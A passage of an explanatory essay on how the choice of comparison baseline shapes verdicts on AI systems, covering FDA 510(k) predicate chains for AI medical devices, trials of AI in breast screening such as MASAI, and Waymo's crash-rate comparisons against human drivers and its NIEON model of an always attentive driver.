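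Chains of AI devices may also grow quickly. In 2024, makers used 14 of the 141 predicates for more than one device, and the median time from a predicate's clearance to its reuse was 1.4 years. At that pace, a chain could go through seven generations in ten years. For 510(k) devices in general, Everhart and colleagues found that the newest predicate was 3.6 years old on average, which would give about three generations. With the 2-point margin from the example, the worst-case loss over ten years would be 14 points for seven generations and 6 points for three. The 1.4-year median may not be typical, as it comes from only 14 predicates.

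A device's faults may not be found before the next device relies on the same design. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that 43 of 903 AI devices (4.8%) had been recalled, at a median of 1.2 years after authorization. Many of the 903 were recent, so later recalls would raise both figures. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* also found that recalls were uncommon and came early, and that most involved products without clinical validation.

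The constancy assumption is a particular weakness for AI. A program that performed well on one hospital's scanners in 2021 may do worse on newer scanners or different patients, so its old test results are an unreliable baseline for a successor. But software also makes the remedy cheaper. A tester can run the new program, its predicate and the first program in the chain on the same recent scans, which would be impossible with three hip implants in one patient. The difficulty is getting hold of a competitor's program, or an old version that nobody supports any more. (Developers of general-purpose AI models can drift in the same way if they compare each model only with the one before.)

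Two cleared programs may also disagree with each other. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI that analyzes deposits in the heart's arteries, notes that clearance does not show that current products give comparable measurements. If two programs are each within 2 points of the same predicate, they can be up to 4 points apart. A patient whose hospital changes supplier could appear to get better or worse when the arteries have not changed.

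### Rules for choosing a better baseline

The FDA has tried to improve the choice of predicates without changing the law. Its draft guidance *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), summarized by the engineering consultancy Exponent (2023), recommends that a maker choose a predicate that the FDA cleared using well-established methods and that meets or exceeds expectations for safety and performance. The predicate should have no unresolved safety problems from its use or design, and no design-related recall. The maker should also explain its choice in the public summary of its submission.

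The law firm Covington thought the draft would drastically change how companies look for predicates. But the FDA still listed the document as a draft in March 2026, and its recommendations are not binding, so a maker can still legally use a predicate that fails all four. The public explanation may be the most useful part. Makers did not have to disclose that a predicate had an ongoing recall, according to the University of Minnesota's *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls*. In it, Everhart suggests that makers should explain why their own device does not have the same problem.

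The European Union uses equivalence for a more limited purpose. Under its Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, a maker has to show that its own device is safe, performs as intended and has benefits that outweigh its risks. Equivalence only allows the maker to use another device's clinical data as part of that evidence, and the maker has to pass three tests to do so.

| Test | What the two devices must share |
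|---|---|
| Technical | Similar design, conditions of use, specifications (including software algorithms) and principles of operation |
| Biological | The same materials, touching the same tissues or fluids in a similar way and for a similar time |
| Clinical | The same medical purpose and site in the body, similar patients, the same kind of user and similar performance |

Any remaining differences must be too small to matter clinically for safety or performance. The other device must pass all three tests itself, so a maker cannot combine the material of one product with the design of another. This rule would have been a serious obstacle for the ASR XL, given its mixture of features. An AI program would also have trouble claiming technical equivalence to software without AI.

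The EU is strictest about implants and the highest-risk devices. A maker that claims equivalence to a competitor's device needs a contract giving it full and continuing access to the competitor's technical documents, and few competitors have reason to sign one. The competitor's clinical evaluation must also have met the standard of the 2017 regulation. These requirements make it harder to justify a long series of devices, each by equivalence to the one before, when the first was never tested. The earlier EU rules were looser and allowed the ASR hip implant to be sold in England and Wales.

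### The case for the 510(k) process

Defenders of 510(k) use a different baseline, a system in which every device needs full approval. By the 1980s figures, full approval would take about 60 times as many hours of review per device. Patients would wait longer for small improvements, such as a catheter with a better tip, and some makers would not develop them. Shapiro calls substantial equivalence the right approach for most medical devices. Karaca-Mandic, who was senior author on the Everhart study, says that the process "energizes innovation and competition" and wants to add guidance to it instead of replacing it. The Institute of Medicine, however, concluded that the information needed to tell whether 510(k) helps or hinders innovation does not exist.

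Defenders can also point to recalls. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* found that 12.6% of 510(k) devices had a recall within nine years, compared with 32.0% of devices with premarket approval. For Class I recalls, the most serious kind, the figures were 0.9% and 5.8%. Serious recalls are therefore rare among the thousands of simpler products that go through 510(k), but this does not show that the quicker review is safer, because premarket approval is for riskier devices, such as implantable defibrillators.

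Critics sometimes cite the share of recalled devices that were cleared through 510(k). *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* describes a study of 113 of the most serious recalls between 2005 and 2009, in which 71% involved devices cleared through this pathway. That is lower than the pathway's share of all reviewed devices, which is about 98%. But 13 of the 80 cleared devices in the study belonged to the highest risk class, which is meant for premarket approval.

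Recalls are also an incomplete measure of harm, because a device that underperforms unnoticed may never be recalled. The Institute of Medicine saw no public-health crisis from unsafe devices, but it found the available data on devices in use too poor to support confident conclusions about their safety.

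## Breast screening: comparing AI with one expert, two experts or a trial's control group

Few AI medical devices have been tested in a trial that compares what doctors find with and without them. AI for breast screening has, and it might also replace an existing human safeguard. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) so that the second can catch cancers the first misses. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so researchers have proposed giving some or all of the second reader's work to AI. Whether using AI improves screening depends partly on how many people read each scan before it was introduced.

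### One reader or two

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, while European guidelines recommend two. When the two disagree, a third radiologist or a joint meeting decides whether to recall the woman for more tests, a step known as arbitration or consensus.

*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a study of 257,671 Danish mammograms, found that the first reader alone caught 63.7% of cancers, while double reading with arbitration caught 73.9% with almost the same false-alarm rate. An AI program that caught 70% would therefore catch more cancers than the first reader alone but fewer than double reading.

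False-alarm rates differ even more between countries. *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2021) gives rates of about 2% in Denmark, 3% in the UK and 11% in the US. An AI program that wrongly flagged 5% of healthy women would more than halve the false alarms in the US and more than double them in Denmark.

### How the verdict changed with the comparator

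McKinney and colleagues (2020), in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, described an AI system from Google Health as capable of surpassing human experts. They ran it on stored mammograms and compared its decisions with the radiologists' original ones. In the US data, the AI's false-alarm rate was 5.7 percentage points lower than the radiologists' and its miss rate was 9.4 points lower. In the UK data, the reductions were only 1.2 and 2.7 points. Each comparison was with a single reading of each mammogram, by the only reader in the US and the first reader in the UK. The AI was non-inferior to the UK's second reader and to the joint decision, but not better than either.

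The US radiologists were also a weak baseline. By Freeman and colleagues' figures, they caught 48.1% of the cancers and correctly cleared 80.8% of the healthy women, which is worse than usual in clinical practice. The cases may have been unusually hard, or the radiologists less expert than usual. The study also counted cancers diagnosed up to 27 months after the scan, some of which may not have been visible on it.

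Freeman and colleagues did their review for the UK National Screening Committee, which wanted to know whether the evidence justified using AI. They found 12 studies good enough to include, and the results depended heavily on what the AI was compared with.

| AI compared with | AI systems that were more accurate |
|---|---|
| One radiologist reading a test set in a laboratory | 5 of 5 |
| One radiologist's original decision in real screening | 2 of 36 |
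| The original consensus of two or more radiologists | None |

Most of the 36 systems were entries in a single competition, so "2 of 36" is a poor guide to the products a hospital could buy. The laboratory studies were small, with 1,086 women in total, and between 40% and 74% of the women in each had cancer, compared with less than 1% in real screening.

One of the Swedish studies in the review, by Salim and colleagues, shows how the choice of comparator affects the apparent performance of a single product. The researchers set a commercial AI system to the same false-alarm rate as the first reader, 3.4%, and it missed 18.1% of cancers.

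| Baseline | Cancers missed | False alarms | The AI's misses in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 22.6% | 3.4% | 20% fewer |
| Second reader | 19.9% | 2.8% | 9% fewer |
| Consensus | 15.0% | 1.5% | 21% more |

Chance could explain the differences in misses in the last two rows, but the AI's false-alarm rate was clearly more than double that of the consensus. Two other commercial systems in the same study missed about a third of cancers, more than any of these baselines.

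The organizers tested the competing systems on data from 68,008 Swedish women. When they set the best entry to catch as many cancers as the first reader, it wrongly flagged 120 of every 1,000 healthy women, compared with the reader's 33. When they set it to catch as many as the consensus, it wrongly flagged 188, compared with 15 for the consensus.

According to the European Society of Breast Imaging's *ESR Essentials*, a later review of sixteen studies also found that AI did better than radiologists in reader studies, where they read a prepared set of scans, but only about as well as radiologists' original decisions in real screening.

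A European screening program that replaces one of its two readers with AI should compare a radiologist working with AI and arbitration against two radiologists with arbitration. None of these comparisons does quite that. The competition's organizers simulated part of it by combining the eight best entries with the first reader's decisions. At the same miss rate as the first reader alone, the combination cut false alarms from 3.3% to 1.5%. Combining the entries with the consensus brought no significant improvement. Freeman and colleagues left such simulations out of their main results because nobody knew how radiologists would behave when working with AI.

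### The MASAI trial

A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) has since tested that directly. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10.

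The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on marks showing suspicious areas, after first reading the scan without them. For roughly the riskiest 1% of scans, they had instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they always made the final decision. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to determine which group's scans to read, so the same pool of 16 people read scans from both groups.

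*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what the screening found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that were diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

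| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. The reduction in work depends on the baseline having two readers. With AI, radiologists made about 1.15 readings per woman, including those at consensus meetings, so a US clinic where one radiologist reads each scan would do about 15% more reading if it adopted the same procedure.

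The gain in detection, however, would probably look larger against a single reader. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues), the trial's first report, cites an analysis in which the second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. If that holds in Sweden, one radiologist without AI would have found about 4.5 per 1,000, and the 6.4 found with AI in the trial would be an increase of about 40%.

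The researchers also set a fixed safety limit. After 80,000 women had enrolled, they could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate was 3 cancers per 1,000 women or lower. This was lenient, because the program normally found about 5 per 1,000. A rate of 3.5 would have passed, even though it meant missing 30% of the cancers that screening usually finds. The actual rate at that point was 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the control group.

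Lång and colleagues set a non-inferiority margin of 20% for interval cancers, so the procedure with AI could pass if the data ruled out a larger increase. They say they chose the margin by weighing interval cancers against the saving in work. At the control group's rate, the margin allows up to 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The procedure passed narrowly, but the result does not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

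Better reading could have prevented only some of the interval cancers. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. The control group had about 93 interval cancers, so an error-free reader might have prevented roughly 19 to 28 of them. The AI group had about 82 interval cancers, about 11 fewer than the control group.

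### Earlier detection or overdiagnosis

The trial's results can be quoted as 29% more cancers detected, a 26% lower miss rate (19.5% instead of 26.2%), or 12% fewer interval cancers. The first two figures are statistically significant and the third is not. The miss rate fell more than the number of interval cancers because it is that number divided by all known cancers, so it falls whenever screening finds more cancers, even ones that would never have harmed anyone.

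Randomization should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers. But the detected and interval cancers add up to about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group, and chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 65. Without AI, some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found later, at the next screening or through symptoms. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime, so treatment could only harm her.

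*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, interprets the extra cancers as suggesting a real benefit, because most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Hernström and colleagues also found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are the most likely to be harmless. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade. Overdiagnosis would also produce small cancers that have not spread, so size and stage cannot show whether finding the extra cancers was a benefit or overdiagnosis.

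Later screening rounds will be more informative. If AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, the AI group should later have fewer cancers than the control group, especially advanced ones. The interval cancers so far are an encouraging sign, with 38 larger than 2 cm in the AI group and 48 in the control group, but the numbers are small.

### What the control group settles

The trial avoided several problems with reader studies. Its radiologists were looking for only a few cancers per 1,000 women, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Their decisions also affected real patients, since a needless recall meant tests and worry and a missed cancer could delay treatment, whereas radiologists in a laboratory know that their decisions will have neither effect.

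A trial also measures how AI changes the behavior of the person using it. The MASAI researchers hoped that a low risk score would make radiologists less likely to raise a false alarm and that a high score would make them less likely to miss a cancer. This influence carries a risk of automation bias, but the radiologists did not always follow the scores. They were instructed to recall most of the scans in about the top 1% by risk, but they recalled only 38.9% of them.

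The radiologists' behavior may also have changed over time. The increase in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to use the AI and perhaps trusting it more, though chance could also explain the rise. Lång and colleagues warn that if AI proves safe, radiologists may come to rely on it too much. Screening in the trial lasted 20 months, so the results cannot show how radiologists would behave after ten years.

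Randomization did not remove every source of bias. The radiologists knew which group they were reading for, so they may have been more careful with one than the other. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read the AI group's single-reader scans, but this rule excluded just one of the 16.

The trial took place in one Swedish region, with one AI product and one make of scanner. Radiologists at a single center read all the scans. Most were experienced, and they recalled only about 2% of women. A US clinic with more false alarms and a single reader could get quite different results. The trial did not record race or ethnicity.

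Comparison with the control group also tests only whether the whole package is better than two radiologists without AI. No group had two radiologists read every scan with AI, so the trial cannot show whether a second reader would have found more cancers in the scans that only one radiologist read. Two radiologists using AI may be the best available alternative for a program with enough staff. Hernström and colleagues describe a Spanish study in which AI-supported double reading raised detection on mammograms from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000, but the study used earlier patients as its baseline, and the double reading saved no work.

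The trial also had no group screened by AI alone, but Lång and colleagues' figures for the first 80,000 women give some idea of how that might perform. Radiologists found only 6 of the AI group's 244 cancers among the 30,464 scans that scored 1 to 7. If the AI had cleared those scans by itself, radiologists would have had about two-thirds fewer readings to do, and screening would have missed those 6 cancers. But if the AI had also recalled every woman with a score of 10, the recall rate would have been at least 7.2%, more than three times the actual 2.2%. Six missed cancers may also be an underestimate, because the radiologists knew the scores were low when they read the scans.

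### Other large studies and their baselines

Several other large studies have reported more cancers with AI, but their baselines differ.

| Study | Baseline | Change in cancers detected |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Two radiologists, women assigned at random | +29% |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | Two radiologists reading the same scans | +4% with AI replacing one, −2% with AI replacing both |
| AI-STREAM, South Korea | One radiologist | +14% |
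| PRAIM, Germany | Two radiologists, no random assignment | +18% |
| Danish program | Double reading before AI | +17% |

The AI-STREAM and ScreenTrustCAD results come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review published in September 2026. In ScreenTrustCAD, the AI and two radiologists read every scan, and the radiologists did not see the AI's results. This design makes it easy to compare different combinations of readers on the same women, but it cannot show how radiologists behave when they can see the AI's results. The AI also did not recall women by itself. The scans it flagged went to a consensus meeting of radiologists.

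In AI-STREAM, which took place in South Korea, the baseline was a single radiologist, and AI was added to that radiologist's reading. Cancer detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 women, with no significant change in recalls. The single-radiologist baseline makes AI-STREAM more relevant than MASAI to a US clinic deciding whether to buy such a program, although the populations differ.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* summarizes the German and Danish results. In Germany, PRAIM covered 463,094 women and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 without, at a similar recall rate. PRAIM is more than four times the size of MASAI, but it did not assign women at random, so those screened with AI may have differed from the others. In Denmark, false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63% after the screening program introduced AI, but any other change over the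 same period, such as in staff or equipment, could have contributed.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM and estimated a 13% increase, with an interval from 17% lower to 55% higher. It advised readers not to use this estimate because the studies addressed different questions. The estimate averages comparisons with one radiologist and comparisons with two, so it does not describe a choice that any clinic faces.

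### Deciding what counts as a cancer

To measure a miss rate, researchers need a way to decide which women had cancer, called a reference standard. Biopsy is the most reliable, but doctors cannot biopsy every healthy woman. In studies of stored scans, most of the women who had biopsies had been recalled by the original radiologists. If AI flags a cancer that the radiologists missed, the study counts it as a correct detection only if the cancer is found during follow-up, and otherwise counts it as a false alarm.

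In the invented example below, ten women have breast cancer. The radiologists find seven of the cancers. The AI finds six of those seven and two that the radiologists missed, one of which causes symptoms within two years.

| What counts as a cancer | Known cancers | Found by radiologists | Found by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those the radiologists found | 7 | 7 (100%) | 6 (86%) |
| Those, plus any that appear within two years | 8 | 7 (88%) | 7 (88%) |
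| Every cancer present | 10 | 7 (70%) | 8 (80%) |

The AI does worse by the first standard, equally well by the second and better by the third, but nobody can apply the third standard in practice. No AI can outperform the radiologists' consensus when that consensus is the reference standard.

Freeman and colleagues judged that the reference standard created a high or unclear risk of bias in 11 of their 12 studies. Seven studies spent less than two years following up women who had been cleared, and two of the studies that used AI to sort scans did not follow them up at all. The reviewers thought the most likely effect was to make AI look better at catching cancers, and worse at avoiding false alarms, than it was.

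The choice of standard can also affect a comparison between two versions of the same product. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study from 2026, compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share hardly changed (44.5%, compared with 45.0%). The newer version's scores therefore matched the radiologists' findings more often, but it was no better at flagging the cancers they had missed, which a second reader is meant to catch.

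A randomized trial reduces this problem because researchers can compare the number of interval cancers in the two groups without knowing whether each woman had cancer. But a biopsy cannot show whether a cancer is overdiagnosed, meaning that it would never have harmed the patient. Estimates of the overdiagnosed share of screen-detected cancers range from 1% to 54%, according to Freeman and colleagues. The MASAI trial supports the claim that AI-supported screening, with a second radiologist only for the highest-risk scans, finds more cancers than double reading without AI, but later screening rounds are needed to narrow the estimate of how many of the extra cancers were overdiagnosed. The trial does not yet show that women live longer as a result, and deaths are not among its planned outcomes.

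## Driverless cars: the average driver and the always attentive driver

Driverless taxis have no control group like the MASAI trial's, because passengers choose their own rides. The baseline has to come from records of how people drive or from a model of a better driver. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, uses both. Its crash studies compare its cars with all the human drivers around them, including drunk and distracted ones, while its safety tests use a simulated driver who is never impaired and never looks away.

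### Waymo and the average driver

Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison covers 127 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to September 2025. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared those miles with human driving in the same places, on the same kinds of day and at the same hours.

| Crashes involving | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
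|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% lower |
| An airbag deployment | 86% lower | 80% to 93% lower |
| A serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% lower |

The figures include every crash, no matter who was at fault. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) puts the difference at 359 fewer injury crashes, or about 2.8 fewer per million miles.

Waymo also publishes running totals, which covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than average drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury (about 3 instead of 58). The comparison accounts for where Waymo drives but not for the time of day.

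### How to build an average driver

A national average would be a poor baseline for any one city. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis have fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. The time of day also matters, because human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are roughly two to six times the overall average, and the share of driving done overnight is about four times as high for Waymo as for people.

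Scanlon and colleagues calculate that people driving when and where Waymo does would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the overall population, depending on the type of crash. If Waymo were compared with the overall population instead, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be between 69% and 75%.

Comparing driverless taxis with human drivers at the same hour is fairer in one way, because a taxi at 2 a.m. is more likely to meet a drunk driver. But it also puts more drunk drivers into the baseline. A sober taxi driver on the same shift would face the same traffic, but would presumably crash less often than the average driver at 2 a.m.

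People also leave many crashes unreported, while Waymo has to report even minor ones to the US road safety regulator. The regulator estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the police count by 0.68, which raises the human rate by 47%. In the June 2026 figures, the corrected human rate is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's is 0.67, which is 82% lower. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's would be 74% lower. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse on those measures than they are.

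A comparison can also mislead by mixing crashes with crashed vehicles. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so the United States has 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the human crash rate would make Waymo look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

Waymo's human benchmark includes impaired drivers because nobody has a good local estimate of how many miles they drive. As an invented example, suppose they account for 30% of injury crashes and 2% of miles. Everyone else would crash at 0.70/0.98, or 71%, of the average rate. Excluding impaired drivers from the benchmark would therefore reduce Waymo's advantage from 82% fewer crashes to 75% fewer. Unimpaired drivers would match Waymo only if their crash rate were 18% of the average.

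Waymo's advantage in injuries comes partly from its cars often travelling empty between passengers, whereas a human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a separate study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, examined 64 Waymo crashes and found that the Waymo was empty in 31. Of those 31, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes in which the Waymo had passengers. However, empty seats do not affect whether airbags deploy, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injuries.

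### An independent check

Teoh and colleagues adjusted for unreported crashes by lowering the driverless count rather than raising the human one. They read the companies' crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's expensive sensors. Only 22% of 736 incidents met that standard, including those they marked "maybe".

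Over about 50 million driverless miles up to December 2024, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same urban areas (95% interval 60% to 75%). For injury crashes it was 81% lower. The judgments were subjective, but the injury result is close to Waymo's own.

Among its three biggest markets, Waymo reports the largest reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, but Teoh and colleagues found that its police-reportable crash rate was only 35% lower there, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting to police may explain the low figure. Comparing the human baselines for injury crashes points to another cause.

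| City | IIHS human rate | IIHS rate, corrected for unreported crashes | Waymo's human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The rates are per million miles, and the middle column applies Waymo's correction to the IIHS figures. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, that correction accounts for nearly all of the difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times the corrected IIHS figure. The most likely reason is that Waymo weights its benchmark toward the dense streets where its taxis drive, while Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo's method is better for judging how well its cars drive, if the weighting is accurate. A reader who sees only "90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco" cannot tell how much that figure depends on the weighting.

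### Newer cars and professional drivers

A passenger who chooses a Waymo might otherwise ride in a new car with automatic emergency braking rather than an average car. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested how much that difference matters using third-party liability claims, in which someone else seeks payment for damage or injury. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the study covered 25.3 million Waymo miles in four cities. It compared Waymo with all human-driven vehicles and, separately, with models from 2018 to 2021 that have modern driver assistance.

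| Type of claim | Compared with all vehicles | Compared with recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 88% fewer | 86% fewer |
| Bodily injury | 92% fewer | 90% fewer |

Using recent models as the harder baseline makes little difference because they were not much better than the average vehicle. The rounded percentages imply that they had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than all vehicles. The technology may not explain the whole difference, since people who buy new cars may also drive differently from people who don't. The recent models also still had human drivers, some of whom were drunk or looking at a phone.

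Liability claims reflect responsibility better than police reports, which also count crashes where someone else hits the car from behind. Using claims favors Waymo. Teoh and colleagues judged that its car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes.

Professional drivers are a more natural comparison for a driverless taxi, but the data on them are poor. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) collected early figures for San Francisco. Uber's human drivers had 15.5 crashes per million miles, and Waymo had 14.1 per million over roughly its first million driverless miles. Waymo's rate was 9% lower, but it was based on about 14 crashes, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

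Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, published two other datasets on human ride-hail drivers, with rates of 36.2 and 50.5 crashes per million miles. The same Waymo figure is 61% below the first rate and 72% below the second. Cruise's own driverless cars had about 60 crashes per million miles, which is worse than any of the three human baselines. Waymo has driven far more since then, but it says that no public data cover ride-hail drivers across a wide enough range of crash types for a fuller comparison.

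### A model of an always attentive driver

Teoh and colleagues distinguish between how people drive on average and how well a person could drive. Waymo's NIEON model ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict") represents something close to the second. This modeled driver is always attentive but not error-free, so it can still react too late to avoid a crash.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* describes how the model responds to an emergency, such as an oncoming car turning left across the driver's path. The Waymo paper, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, dates from 2022, and the engineering society SAE scheduled it for publication in 2026.

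1. The driver starts with an expectation, that the other car will wait. Analysts mark the moment when the first surprising evidence appears and the moment when it is clear that the car is turning. The time between them is the ramp-up time.
2. A formula converts this into a response time. Waymo fitted a straight line to data from real crashes and near-crashes in which the drivers had their eyes on the road. The more gradually the danger emerges, the longer the response takes.
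3. The model brakes, reaching a maximum deceleration of 8.3 metres per second squared in about 0.28 seconds.
4. The simulation also tries braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right. In each swerve, the model steers toward a point 4 metres to the side and, at 45 mph, about 22 metres ahead. Waymo discards any swerve that would leave the road or hit a fixed object.

The limits on braking and swerving come mainly from what people did in real emergencies. The response time, which is adjustable, matters most because a car at 45 mph travels 2 metres in a tenth of a second. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that Waymo uses NIEON to decide whether its software passes simulated tests, and makes the tests stricter or more lenient by moving the pass threshold. This is similar to choosing a quicker or slower percentile of attentive drivers.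 The claim "better than an always attentive driver" is therefore precise only if the developer also states which percentile it chose.

NIEON has no crash rate because no human driver stays in that state all the time, so nobody can count the miles driven in it. It can serve as a baseline only in simulations of particular events.

### Reconstructed fatal crashes

To compare Waymo's system with NIEON, Scanlon and colleagues began with the 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An engineering firm that did not know the purpose of the work reconstructed the 91 crashes for which there was enough information. Where the vehicle and road were suitable, Waymo then simulated the crash with its software in place of one of the original drivers.

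In 52 simulations the software took the place of the driver whose unexpected move had started the crash. It avoided all 52 crashes, mostly by not running the light or drifting out of the lane. In the other 39, it took the place of the driver who had to respond. Early caution, such as slowing down before a junction, avoided 20 of those crashes. Three were unavoidable because another vehicle hit the car from behind. The remaining 16 required urgent braking or steering, and only these tested the software against NIEON.

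| Baseline | Collisions in the 16 emergencies | How Waymo compares, with 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The original drivers | 16 | 75% fewer |
| NIEON | 6 | 33% fewer |
| An error-free driver | 0 | 4 more; no percentage exists |

The original drivers crashed in all 16 cases because Waymo chose only fatal crashes. This leaves out drivers who met the same danger and avoided it. An average driver would have crashed in fewer than 16 of these situations, so Waymo's 75% figure is little evidence of how the software compares with an average driver.

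NIEON is a more meaningful baseline for these cases, but Waymo's software and NIEON differ by only two collisions. The gap is clearer in the estimated risk of serious injury, which fell by 93% with Waymo's software and 84% with NIEON, so the software left less than half as much risk. All six of NIEON's collisions involved a vehicle turning left across its path, and in three of them it had not begun to react before the impact.

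The comparison also tests only NIEON's response to emergencies, although NIEON is called an "ideal driver". NIEON takes over once an emergency has begun, so it starts with the speed and position set by Waymo's software and with any benefit from that software's earlier caution. In one case, NIEON's outcome was slightly worse than the real driver's because the real driver had been going just under the speed limit, while Waymo's software was driving at the limit. Early caution avoided more of the 39 crashes than emergency maneuvers did, but Waymo had no model of how cautious a good human driver would have been before the emergency.

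Waymo ran the simulations on its own platform, though it assumed slower processing than its cars usually have. A larger limitation is that a set of human crashes contains only situations that people handled badly, so it leaves out those that people handle well and the software does not.

### What UK and UN rules require

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses both kinds of baseline. It requires the government to write safety principles with two aims: automated vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and their use should make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. The second aim compares the roads with how safe they would be without automated vehicles, so its baseline includes the drunk drivers and other below-average drivers that the first aim leaves out.

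A vehicle can meet one of these aims without meeting the other. In the invented figures from earlier, unimpaired drivers crash at 71% of the average rate. A system that crashed at 80% of the average rate would make the roads safer if it replaced a cross-section of ordinary driving. But it would crash about 12% more often than unimpaired drivers, and careful and competent drivers presumably crash even less often than they do. The Act sets no crash rate for such a driver, and one cannot be calculated from police statistics.

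The UN's 2021 rules for automated lane keeping on highways make a similar standard more exact by turning it into a model of a "careful" and "competent" driver. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a careful model must notice a risk in time, and a competent one must be representative of human drivers' skill. An engineer can put the model into a simulated emergency, such as another car cutting in, and calculate whether it would have avoided the collision. The automated system should avoid any collision that the model would have avoided.

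The Japanese model in those rules brakes much like NIEON, but NIEON can also swerve. Scanlon and colleagues criticize the UN approach for using a fixed response time, because people react faster to some dangers than to others and it is often unclear when to start timing. But a fixed time is easier for a regulator to check, and a manufacturer cannot adjust it. The UN model also covers only the emergencies written into the rules, while the British phrase applies to all driving, so someone has to decide what it means in each case.

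### Is beating the average enough?

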